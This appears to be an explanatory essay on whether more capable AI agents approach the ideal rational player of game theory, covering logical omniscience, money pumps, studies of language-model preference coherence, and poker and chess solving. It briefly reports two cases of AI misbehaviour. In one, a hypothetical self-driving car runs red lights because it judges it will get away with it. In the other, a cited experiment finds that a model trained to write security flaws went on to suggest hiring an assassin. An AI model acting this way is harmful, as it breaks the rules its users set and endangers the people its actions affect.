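# Do more capable AI agents approach the ideal player of game theory?

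## What does game theory assume its players know?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its standard models assume ideal players, who have coherent preferences, see every logical consequence of what they know, and have common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality. No human being fits that description. AI programs already outplay the best people at chess, Go and poker, which raises the question of whether AI agents come closer to the ideal player as they become more capable. Capability here means how hard a problem an agent can solve with the resources it has, which researchers gauge with tests or by computing power. Strategic situations may also get harder as the agents in them improve, so that the gap to the ideal never closes. Understanding either possibility requires an exact definition of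 the ideal player.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a utility for each player under each combination of strategies, which is a number showing how much she values the result. A strategy is a complete plan. In chess, it would include a reply to every position that could arise, even positions the plan itself avoids. A small game can illustrate the other definitions. Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's choice. Up with left gives each player 3, down with right gives each player 1, and any other combination gives both 0.

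A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. If Bob goes left, Ann's best response is up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest. Up with left is an equilibrium, and so is down with right, although both players prefer the first. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) built his theory on this idea, for participants who act independently and without communication. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In matching pennies, two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each to show heads with probability one half. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if such mixed strategies are allowed.

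A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A teacher who announces an exam date to the whole class makes the date common knowledge. If she instead writes to each pupil privately, every pupil knows the date, but none knows that the others do.

A rationalizable strategy is consistent with common knowledge of rationality because it is a best response to some belief the player could reasonably hold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column, and each cell lists Ann's payoff first, then Bob's.

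| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Playing right earns Bob nothing whatever Ann does, and playing left always earns him something, so a rational Bob never plays right. Bottom is a good choice for Ann only if she thinks Bob is likely to play right, so a rational Ann who knows that Bob is rational never plays bottom. This reasoning rules out nothing else, which leaves top and middle for Ann and left and centre for Bob.

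Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed rationalizability independently in 1984, and other theorists soon proved the general result behind the example. Rational players with common belief in one another's rationality play only strategies that survive this repeated deletion, and for every surviving combination there is some set of beliefs under which such players would choose it. (With three or more players the match is exact only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.)

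The surviving strategies include top for Ann and centre for Bob. Ann plays top because she expects left, Bob plays centre because he expects middle, and they get 1 each where they could have had 3. Neither made an error of reasoning, but their guesses about each other were wrong, and the result is not a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium requires players' beliefs about each other to be correct as well as reasonable, and common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that they are correct.

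### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

To prove results of this kind, theorists need a formal account of what a player knows. The usual one, which Robert Aumann brought into game theory in 1976, begins with a set of possible states, each a full description of one way things could be, including what every player does. A player cannot tell the actual state apart from some others, and she knows whatever is true in all the states she cannot rule out.

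Let Π(w) be the set of states that Ann cannot rule out when the true state is w. A statement corresponds to the set E of states in which it is true. Ann knows E at w exactly when every state in Π(w) is also in E, written Π(w) ⊆ E. Suppose both players in the small up-down game have chosen but neither has seen the other's choice. There are four states, one for each combination of choices. If Ann chose up, the states she cannot rule out are up-left and up-right. She therefore knows that she chose up, but not whether she and Bob have coordinated.

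The definition looks innocent. It has a strong consequence, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Suppose E implies F. Then F is true in every state in which E is true, so E ⊆ F.
2. Suppose Ann knows E at w. Then Π(w) ⊆ E.
3. Whatever lies inside E lies inside F, so Π(w) ⊆ F.
4. By the definition, Ann knows F at w.

Ann does no thinking in this derivation. She knows F immediately, whether it follows from E by one obvious inference or by a proof of ten thousand pages. Even with no information at all, she knows every truth of logic and mathematics, because such truths hold in every state, including every state she cannot rule out. Knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows is called logical omniscience.

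*Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki, 2017) uses Goldbach's conjecture as an illustration. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had settled it when Solaki wrote. It is either true in all possible states or false in all of them, so every player in every model of this type already knows the answer.

Modeling players' beliefs instead of their knowledge does not avoid this problem. If Ann gives an event E probability 1, and F holds whenever E does, she gives F probability 1 too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in every model of this family, it is common knowledge that the players believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs. A theorist therefore cannot use these models to describe a player who merely suspects that her opponent has overlooked such a consequence.

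Theorists know that nobody is omniscient in this way, and Solaki reviews their usual defences of the assumption. Some compare it to the frictionless plane in physics. They treat human fallibility as friction, which a theorist may ignore because reasoning eventually settles where a perfect reasoner would have ended up. Others say that the benefits of the simplification far outweigh its drawbacks, or that the model describes how people ought to reason. Solaki accepts none of these defences, arguing that there is no theoretical or empirical reason to expect reasoning to settle into perfect rationality when new information constantly disturbs it. The standard for how people ought to reason could instead be a moderately rational agent, who makes finite chains of inference and avoids blatant contradictions. Solaki studies bounded agents, which have limited time, memory or computing power. They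 miss remote consequences but still draw easy ones, as a person does who sees rain and takes a coat.

The evidence in that dispute is about people. For AI agents, the friction comparison becomes the claim that friction falls as computing power rises, which is different and easier to test.

### Chess, and two kinds of not knowing

Chess is a clear example of what omniscience would mean in play. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the drawing rules prevent a game from going on forever. So in principle a player could work backwards from the end of the game. The player would first label every final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Each position whose possible next positions all have labels would then get the best label that the player to move can reach. Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. Repeating it would eventually label the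 opening position with the result of perfect play.

The label follows logically from the rules, so an ideal player who knows the rules knows the label before the first move. If it is a win for White, she also knows a strategy that forces the win. Two ideal players would therefore have no reason to play. Actual players know the rules just as well, but nobody has established the label, because there are far too many positions for any computer to work through. Solaki uses the same observation to criticize the standard model, arguing that many games would be pointless if everyone who knew the position also played the winning strategy that follows from it.

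A chess player and a poker player therefore lack different things. A poker player does not know her opponent's cards and cannot work them out by thought alone; she needs new information. The chess player has all the information but has not worked out what follows from it. The standard model can represent ignorance of facts very well. If Ann cannot tell one state from another, Π(w) contains both, and a branch of the theory, beginning with John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68, treats players who are unsure of each other's payoffs or information. But the model cannot represent a failure to deduce. No possible arrangement of states corresponds to a player who knows the rules of chess but not the game's value.

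An ideal player can thus be very ignorant. She may lose at poker to a weaker player with better cards, and she may regret a choice once she learns what she could not have known. A player has failed to deduce something, rather than lacked a fact, if more thinking with no new observation would settle the question. More computing power directly helps with failures to deduce, but it helps with missing facts only to the extent that the agent can use it to gather them or to infer more from the evidence it has.

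### The guessing game

One assumption about the ideal player is easy to miss in chess, because a strategy that forces a win works against any opponent. In most games, a player's best choice depends on what the others will do. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Suppose each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and it makes no sense to name anything higher. A player needs only arithmetic to see this. If she also knows that the others have seen it, she can conclude that nobody will go above 66.7, so the target is at most 44.4. If she knows that the others know this about one another, the bound falls to 29.6. After k rounds of this reasoning the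 bound is 100 × (2/3)^k, which drops below 1 at the twelfth round but does not reach 0 in any finite number of rounds. Reaching 0 requires common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Everyone then names 0, which is also the game's Nash equilibrium, because if all the others name 0, nobody gains by naming anything else.

The strength of the argument depends on how players are paid. If each player earns more the closer she comes to the target, a guess above 66.7 always does worse than 66.7, and the deletions are the ones that define rationalizable strategies. If a single prize goes to the closest guess, 80 is never better than 66.7 and is sometimes worse, but both guesses win if everyone else says 100. Ruling out 80 then takes a slightly stronger notion of rationality, under which a player avoids a strategy if another is never worse and sometimes better.

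A level-k player reasons only k steps and assumes the others reason one step fewer. Level-0 players do no strategic reasoning, and we can suppose their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and, in a large group, guesses 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8.

A flawless reasoner who knows that all the other players are level-1 should guess 22.2. If she names 0 because it is game theory's solution, she loses to anyone who says 20. Guessing 0 is right only for someone with good reason to think the others will guess close to 0, and her own reasoning ability, however great, does not make them do so.

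### The three parts of the ideal player

The ideal player of game theory has coherent preferences. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she prefers tea to cocoa, and when choosing among gambles, she picks the one with the highest probability-weighted average utility. She is also logically omniscient, meaning she knows everything that follows from what she knows. She and the other players have common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality.

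Theorists often divide game theory's assumptions about players into two parts. In a reply to critics of game theory, Myerson (1992) named its most important assumptions as the rationality of the agents and common knowledge of the model. By rationality he meant consistently maximising utility, which follows from axioms that most people find compelling but that experimental subjects often violate. He derived common knowledge from the assumption that players are "intelligent", meaning that each knows at least as much about the game as the social scientists who study it. If the scientists' model is a good one, intelligent players know that it is. The scientists know that the players know this, so the players must know it too, and the same reasoning applies at each further level of knowledge.

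Myerson does not list unlimited deduction among his assumptions about players. It is implicit in the formal account of knowledge. His standard of intelligence is also relative, since players need only match the people studying them. A player could meet it and still miss every consequence that those people miss. In chess, for example, players and theorists both miss consequences of the rules.

Coherent preferences and unlimited deduction are properties of a single agent, so one could in principle measure how closely an agent approaches them in isolation. Common knowledge is a relation between agents. If Bob is unsure whether Ann is rational, then Ann's rationality is not common knowledge, and improving her reasoning will not make it so unless Bob learns that she is rational. Similarly, training a better AI model changes the model's own properties directly, but it changes what other agents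 know about the model, and what the model knows about their knowledge, only indirectly. There is also a dispute over whether a group of players who all reason about each other can satisfy all of these assumptions without contradiction.

### What it would mean to approach the ideal

The question is whether an agent gets closer to the ideal player as it becomes more capable, and whether the answer changes when the other agents in the game also become more capable. "Closer" can mean at least three things.

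An agent may approach the ideal in an absolute sense that doesn't depend on an observer: it misses fewer of the consequences of what it knows, and its remaining mistakes do it less harm. Anyone can check a noughts and crosses player against this standard, because the game is small enough to solve. The standard also exists for chess, because the rules fix the value of every position, but in most positions no one can compute that value to see how far off a move is.

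An agent may instead approach the ideal as seen by an observer, who finds it harder and harder to predict where the agent will go wrong. This standard depends on the observer. A club player watching a strong chess program can't point to a mistake, but a stronger program may find one at once. An agent can therefore meet the standard for every human observer while its play remains far from perfect.

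Approaching the ideal could also mean that the ideal player becomes a better predictor of play. Theorists use equilibrium and rationalizability both to advise players and to forecast what they will do. In the forecasting sense, AI agents approach the ideal if equilibrium analysis predicts a group's behaviour more accurately as its members grow more capable. This can happen even if the agents don't reason especially well. In the guessing game, a population of simple programs that always name 0 would match the prediction perfectly without deducing anything. A flawless reasoner among level-1 players would name 22.2 instead of the predicted 0.

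## Why might more capable agents come closer to the ideal player?

There are three arguments for expecting AI agents to approach the ideal player as they become more capable. The first is that developers build AI systems to optimise, which is also how economists describe a rational agent. The second is that more computing power lets an agent work out more of the consequences of what it knows. The third is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money to anyone who notices the inconsistency, so competition should correct or remove them. These arguments support different parts of the ideal, but together they do not support all of it.

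### Agents built to optimise

People fall short of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, but software might not. Parkes and Wellman's *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2015) describes AI research as an attempt to build such an agent, which it calls *machina economicus*. AI researchers specify a system's objective, available actions and knowledge, then look for the action that best serves the objective. Economists model consumers and firms in the same way. If the attempt succeeds or comes close, the theories economists use to design markets may fit artificial agents better than they fit people.

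David Parkes gave an example in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with his own school, Harvard SEAS. Under the revelation principle, a market designer need only consider rules that make it best for participants to report their preferences truthfully. Parkes said that human societies have few such institutions. But search engines already run advertising systems in which advertisers state their budgets and goals and algorithms act on them.

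Parkes thought perfect rationality would almost surely stay out of reach in many complex real-world settings, because some problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally. Researchers had by then effectively solved a restricted two-player form of poker, but only after decades of work. He concluded that machina economicus may need its own economic theories to describe how it departs from the ideal.

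Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept that AI systems optimise but give several reasons why economic theory may still mispredict them. Most current AI agents run on language models. Developers make these by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the model predicts the next word of a text well, then adjusting them further so that its answers score highly with human evaluators or fit a list of written principles. They often add hidden instructions on release. Nobody writes down the finished agent's utility function at any point in this process.

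Even when developers specify a reward, they cannot foresee every case, just as the parties to a contract cannot. Parkes imagined telling a self-driving car to reach the city as quickly as possible, and the car running red lights because it judged that it would probably get away with it. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write security flaws into code. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. So an AI agent may well be an optimiser, but nobody can be sure what it is optimising.

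There is also little research on whether AI systems hold stable beliefs, revise them properly or form beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In a 2024 test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. That figure is a poor guide to current models, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation may not hold for the next. They also say that small departures from the theory in individual agents can grow large once the agents respond to one another, and this point should hold up better as models change.

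Developers can deliberately train some preferences into a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open-source model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion. Estimates based on the model's choices among options that were not in its training precisely matched both targets. Deliberate training can therefore produce a coherent preference over a narrow range of choices, but it is much less clear that general training produces coherent preferences over everything else.

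### More computing power, more consequences

The argument from deduction is the simplest of the three. Suppose an agent finds consequences by checking every chain of inference up to a certain length. With more time, it checks all the same chains and some longer ones, so it never draws fewer conclusions. Solaki doubted that human reasoning settles into perfect rationality, because new information keeps disturbing the process. That objection is weaker for a machine that can do more reasoning than a person before new information arrives.

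But each extra step can take far more computing than the last. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play does roughly 35 times as much work to look one move by one player further ahead. A thousand times more computing power lets such a program look about two moves further. Real programs look much further by skipping lines that seem unpromising, but this relies on judgments that may be wrong. Computers have searched some small games completely, and in larger ones the gains from extra power vary a great deal.

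Decisions outside games have the same problem. Bales's philosophical paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) considers an agent that maximises expected utility, the weighted average by which the ideal player chooses among gambles. Such an agent has to consider the possible states of the world. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states, and three hundred give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some researchers argue that an agent can't avoid this problem by merely behaving *as if* it had done the calculation, because if its choices always match the right answer, it must in some way have solved the same intractable problem. Bales does not think this settles the matter, because an agent can describe the world more coarsely, or approximate.

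A more capable agent can use a more detailed description of a problem, which is useful but has more consequences that the agent can miss. Someone who knows only the rules of noughts and crosses can work out everything that follows from them, whereas mathematicians know far more and have derived only a tiny part of what follows. Extra computing power therefore brings an agent closer to omniscience about a fixed problem, as when the same chess program runs on a faster machine. But an agent that uses its extra power to take on larger problems may draw more consequences every year and still draw a smaller share of the total.

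### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A and 30 coins. A trader offers it C for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. It now holds A again, has 3 fewer coins, and is willing to repeat the round. After ten rounds it has A and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump. It doesn't work on an agent with transitive preferences, meaning that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

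This agent looks only one trade ahead. Suppose instead that it knows which three offers are coming, and that refusing any of them ends the trading. Working backwards, it sees that if it holds B, it will pay for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A and 3 coins poorer, while stopping at C costs only 1 coin. It prefers C to A, so it stops. Its preferences are still cyclic, but it has paid 1 coin for something it wanted instead of losing 3. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents with foresight. Still, better deduction can partly substitute for coherent preferences, which weakens the pressure on a capable agent to become coherent.

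The AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea into an argument about advanced AI. Bales reconstructs it using four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A if both options carry the same chance of yielding C instead.
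- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when it is low enough.

A standard theorem shows that an agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument is that agents that violate the conditions are open to money pumps and highly capable AI will not be, so it will behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

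Bales rejects each step. No one has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. An agent that will not accept any risk of C, however small, would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and also to avoid a 0.01% risk. That may be strange, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it does not face a guaranteed loss. Philosophers also dispute whether a money pump exists against an AI with incomplete preferences, although Bales suspects that one does.

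He also doubts that capable AI would avoid money pumps completely. Companies compete in ruthless markets, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic even if no member's are. Such boards survive, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, have the goods to trade and want to cheat it. Coherent preferences also don't protect an agent against fraud, threats or a trader with better information.

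Coherence also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the effort on making an agent better informed about financial markets, for instance. Bales adds the case of an AI with cyclic preferences that is designing its own successor. To make the successor coherent, it must leave out one of its own preferences, say the one for C over A. If the successor then prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which is the opposite of what its designer wants. Bales also presents some evidence, as suggestive only, that intelligence makes coherence harder. Many animals come closer to satisfying the conditions than humans do, and richer preferences leave more room for contradictions.

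His last objection is that describing an agent as an expected-utility maximiser may predict nothing. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. If she values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, she has maximised her utility throughout, even though the trades look like a money pump. Any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can be arbitrary, so the theory makes predictions only when combined with a claim about what the agent values.

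Bales accepts only that competition and development push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where others are likely to exploit them. This is much weaker than the original claim, and it seems right. It implies that agents will be coherent in some situations but not others, and most coherent where mistakes have serious consequences.

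### Are larger language models more coherent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then repeated the question with the order reversed. Each outcome had to keep the same utility in every comparison, so a model could not count as coherent by having a new utility for every question.

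They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The better such a model predicts the choices, the more they resemble those of an agent with a single utility function.

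The fit improved with scale, and larger models had firmer preferences. The largest models produced cycles like the one in the money pump in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes. An agent choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight patterns of choice are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, against 36.6% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models' valuations of gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the possible results.

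One finding is evidence against this. When choosing between money now and more money later, larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first months of delay and slowly after that. Suppose a sum loses value according to 1/(1 + months). An agent takes $1,000 today over $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both dates are a year later, the sums are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. When the year is up, it will switch to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it for each switch. The study inferred discounting from choices about future dates, so it doesn't show whether the models would reverse their choices later.

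Because models can state preferences without acting on them, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. Models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. Cycles again became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose. Many of the preferences, such as a dislike of real-estate work, had no obvious source in training, so the models were becoming more coherent around goals that apparently nobody had set. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page, which the researchers corrected for statistically. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* similarly reports that models' choices were coherent about economic content but changed with the order and make-up of the menu, which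 an ideal player would ignore.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the earlier result more strictly. If a model prefers a modest gain in personal freedom to some other outcome, it should also prefer a larger gain to that outcome. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements. For each ladder and fixed statement, a model passed if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's version as that version improved. The average pass rate over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time, so they understood the order.

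The table below gives the pass rates of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of the three) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

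Coherence did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, and Mini did best in both columns. Reasoning made all three models in that family substantially more coherent, which suggests that deduction can make preferences more consistent as well as work out their consequences. Reasoning helped two of the other models only slightly, and it made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less coherent.

The test is strict, since one small dip fails an otherwise rising curve, and most curves did rise overall. But a model passes if it never changes its answer, however much the statement improves. Opus 4.6 had one of the highest pass rates, but its curves were notably flat, and the researchers had used the same model to write the ladders. The pass rates therefore do not rule out that larger models are more coherent than small ones, though they do show that a model can have few cycles among varied outcomes and still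 make many reversals when the options differ only slightly.

A utility function also has to guide what an agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the utilities of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

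The models could do better work, since telling them to try hard improved quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Promising to fund something harmful made quality worse. If the models had simply not believed in the sponsor, the harmful promises should have had no effect either. On this evidence, capable language models have increasingly consistent rankings, but it remains doubtful that those rankings work as goals.

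### From one agent to several

An agent can have coherent preferences without unlimited powers of deduction, or the reverse. A chess player who ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss has coherent preferences, even if she overlooks every mate in two. A program that proves theorems quickly may have no preferences at all. The selection argument and the experiments on language models therefore support a weak form of convergence towards coherent preferences, while extra computing power allows better deduction. Design can promote either, depending on what developers train for.

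Better reasoning and more coherent preferences don't produce common knowledge. In the game from the previous section, up with left gives Ann and Bob 3 each, down with right gives them 1 each, and anything else gives them nothing. Suppose both are AI agents that reason without error, but Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that training left Bob with a fixed habit of going right. Up is then worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to her and down is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she goes down. Bob expects her to go up, so he goes left. Both get nothing, even though they reasoned correctly and have coherent preferences, because Ann didn't know that Bob had no such habit.

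Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, which people cannot do. This would settle Ann's doubts about Bob if he were a twenty-line program. But if he is a language model, she would find hundreds of billions of numbers, and even the people who build such systems still mostly don't understand how they work. As long as developers make agents more capable by building larger models of this kind, better agents may be harder for others to understand, unless they get better at reading one another just as quickly.

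## In which games has more computing power produced near-ideal play?

More computing power should help most when the problem stays the same size, so games with fixed rules are the cleanest test. Computers have solved some of these games, including Connect Four and checkers. In chess and Go, programs far outplay people, but nobody knows how close they come to perfect play. Comparing these games requires a measure of play that doesn't depend on the opponent.

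### Exploitability

A player's win rate depends on the opponents. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins Bob's coin if the sides match and loses hers if they differ. Suppose Bob shows heads nine times in ten. Ann wins 90% of the rounds by always showing heads, but only 50% if she randomises evenly, as the equilibrium requires. Always showing heads does better than the ideal strategy here, but if Bob notices and switches to tails, Ann loses every round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises testing programs against fixed opponents, because this can reward brittle programs that exploit one opponent's unusual flaws.

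Exploitability is how much an opponent who knew a strategy exactly, and replied in the best way, could gain over the fair value of the game. For a strategy σ,

exploitability(σ) = max_τ u(σ, τ) − v,

where u(σ, τ) is the opponent's average payoff from the reply τ, and v is what the opponent gets when both sides play ideally. In matching pennies, v is 0. If Ann shows heads 60% of the time, Bob's best reply is always tails, which earns him 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 coins a round. Her exploitability is therefore 0.2. It would be 1 if she always showed heads and 0 if she randomised evenly.

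This number measures distance from ideal play because matching pennies has two players and is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium of such a game, so the game has a single value. A strategy with zero exploitability guarantees a player at least that value against any opponent. The game in which Ann chooses up or down has no such value, because each player gets 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other.

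A strategy with zero exploitability need not be the most profitable one. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that it forgoes whatever a player could have won by taking advantage of a weak opponent. Ann gives up 0.8 coins a round if she randomises evenly against the Bob who favours heads. Exploitability measures how safe a strategy is, but not how well a player reads opponents.

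### The solution of limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a form of Texas hold'em for two players in which the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. It is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, yet it has 3.16 × 10^17 possible states. A player can't see her opponent's cards, so she can't tell many of these states apart, which leaves 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. A group based mainly at the University of Alberta announced in *Science* in 2015 that it had essentially solved the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account.

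Their method is a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself over and over. At each decision point it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more each action would have earned than its actual play did. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If, with a certain hand after certain bets, raising would have earned 30 more in total, calling 10 more and folding 20 less, the program then raises three quarters of the time, calls one quarter and never folds.

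Both sides keep adjusting in this way, and their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Once neither side could have done noticeably better with any single fixed strategy, their average strategies are close to best responses to each other, and so form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The Alberta variant, CFR+, also resets negative totals to zero. If folding has a total of −20 and then gains 5, CFR+ starts to fold at once, whereas the older method would have a total of −15 and would not fold until further gains made it positive.

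Treating equivalent hands as one reduced the game to 1.38 × 10^13 decision points, still hundreds of times more than in the largest version solved before. The group ran 200 computers with 24 processor cores each for 68.5 days, or about 900 years on a single core. The program went through the entire game 1,579 times.

The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 milli-big-blinds per game. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the forced bet that sets the stakes. For comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 milli-big-blinds per game.

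Cepheus is therefore not exactly ideal, but the group called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal the difference. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.00064 big blinds. For an observer to be 95% confident that Cepheus is beatable, the player would need an edge of 1.64 times that, or about 1.05 milli-big-blinds per hand. The actual edge of a player who always chooses the best reply to Cepheus is slightly smaller.

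The group claims to have solved the game "weakly", meaning that Cepheus secures the fair value from the start of the game but may not exploit an opponent's mistakes as fully as possible.

Bowling and colleagues also measured earlier programs by their exploitability and by how much they lost to Cepheus over a million pairs of games, both in milli-big-blinds per game.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
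|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 milli-big-blinds a game from it. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor had, but was far more exploitable, because its designers had solved a more detailed model of the game in separate pieces whose strategies could not be safely combined. Exploitability otherwise fell over the years, and the final drop to below 1 milli-big-blind a game came from running an algorithm on the whole game.

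### Poker without a guarantee

In no-limit poker, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which creates far too many betting sequences for a computer to go through as the Alberta group did. Moravčík and colleagues still produced an expert-level program for the two-player game, DeepStack, which they described in *Science* in 2017. A year later, Brown and Sandholm reported that their program Libratus had beaten top professionals. Beating professionals, as Polaris also did in 2008, doesn't establish an upper limit on how much a perfect opponent could win.

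In 2019, Brown and Sandholm followed with a superhuman program for more than two players. With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy offers no guarantee, because two opponents who depart from the equilibrium can reduce a third player's winnings even if that player makes no errors.

Researchers can still train a second program to attack the first. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on what the best reply would win. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this test in a reduced three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits they jointly hold. Attackers won about 1.0 unit a round from a program trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 from later versions. The program had become harder to attack, though the test doesn't measure how much a perfect attacker would still win.

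### What a thousand times more computing buys in chess

For a program that examines every line of play in chess, each extra half-move (one move by one player) takes about 35 times as much work as the last. Multiplying its computing power by K therefore lets it search log K / log 35 half-moves deeper.

A program can skip many lines without risking an error. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now examining another. If the first reply it considers wins for the opponent, it can reject the move without looking at the other 34 replies. Programmers call this alpha–beta pruning. At best, when the program always examines the strongest moves first, it needs to look at only about the square root of the number of positions, so it can search twice as deep with the same computing power.

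The table shows how many extra half-moves each increase in computing power buys. For Go, it assumes 250 legal moves per position.

| Increase in computing power | Chess, every line | Chess, ideal pruning | Go, every line | Go, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

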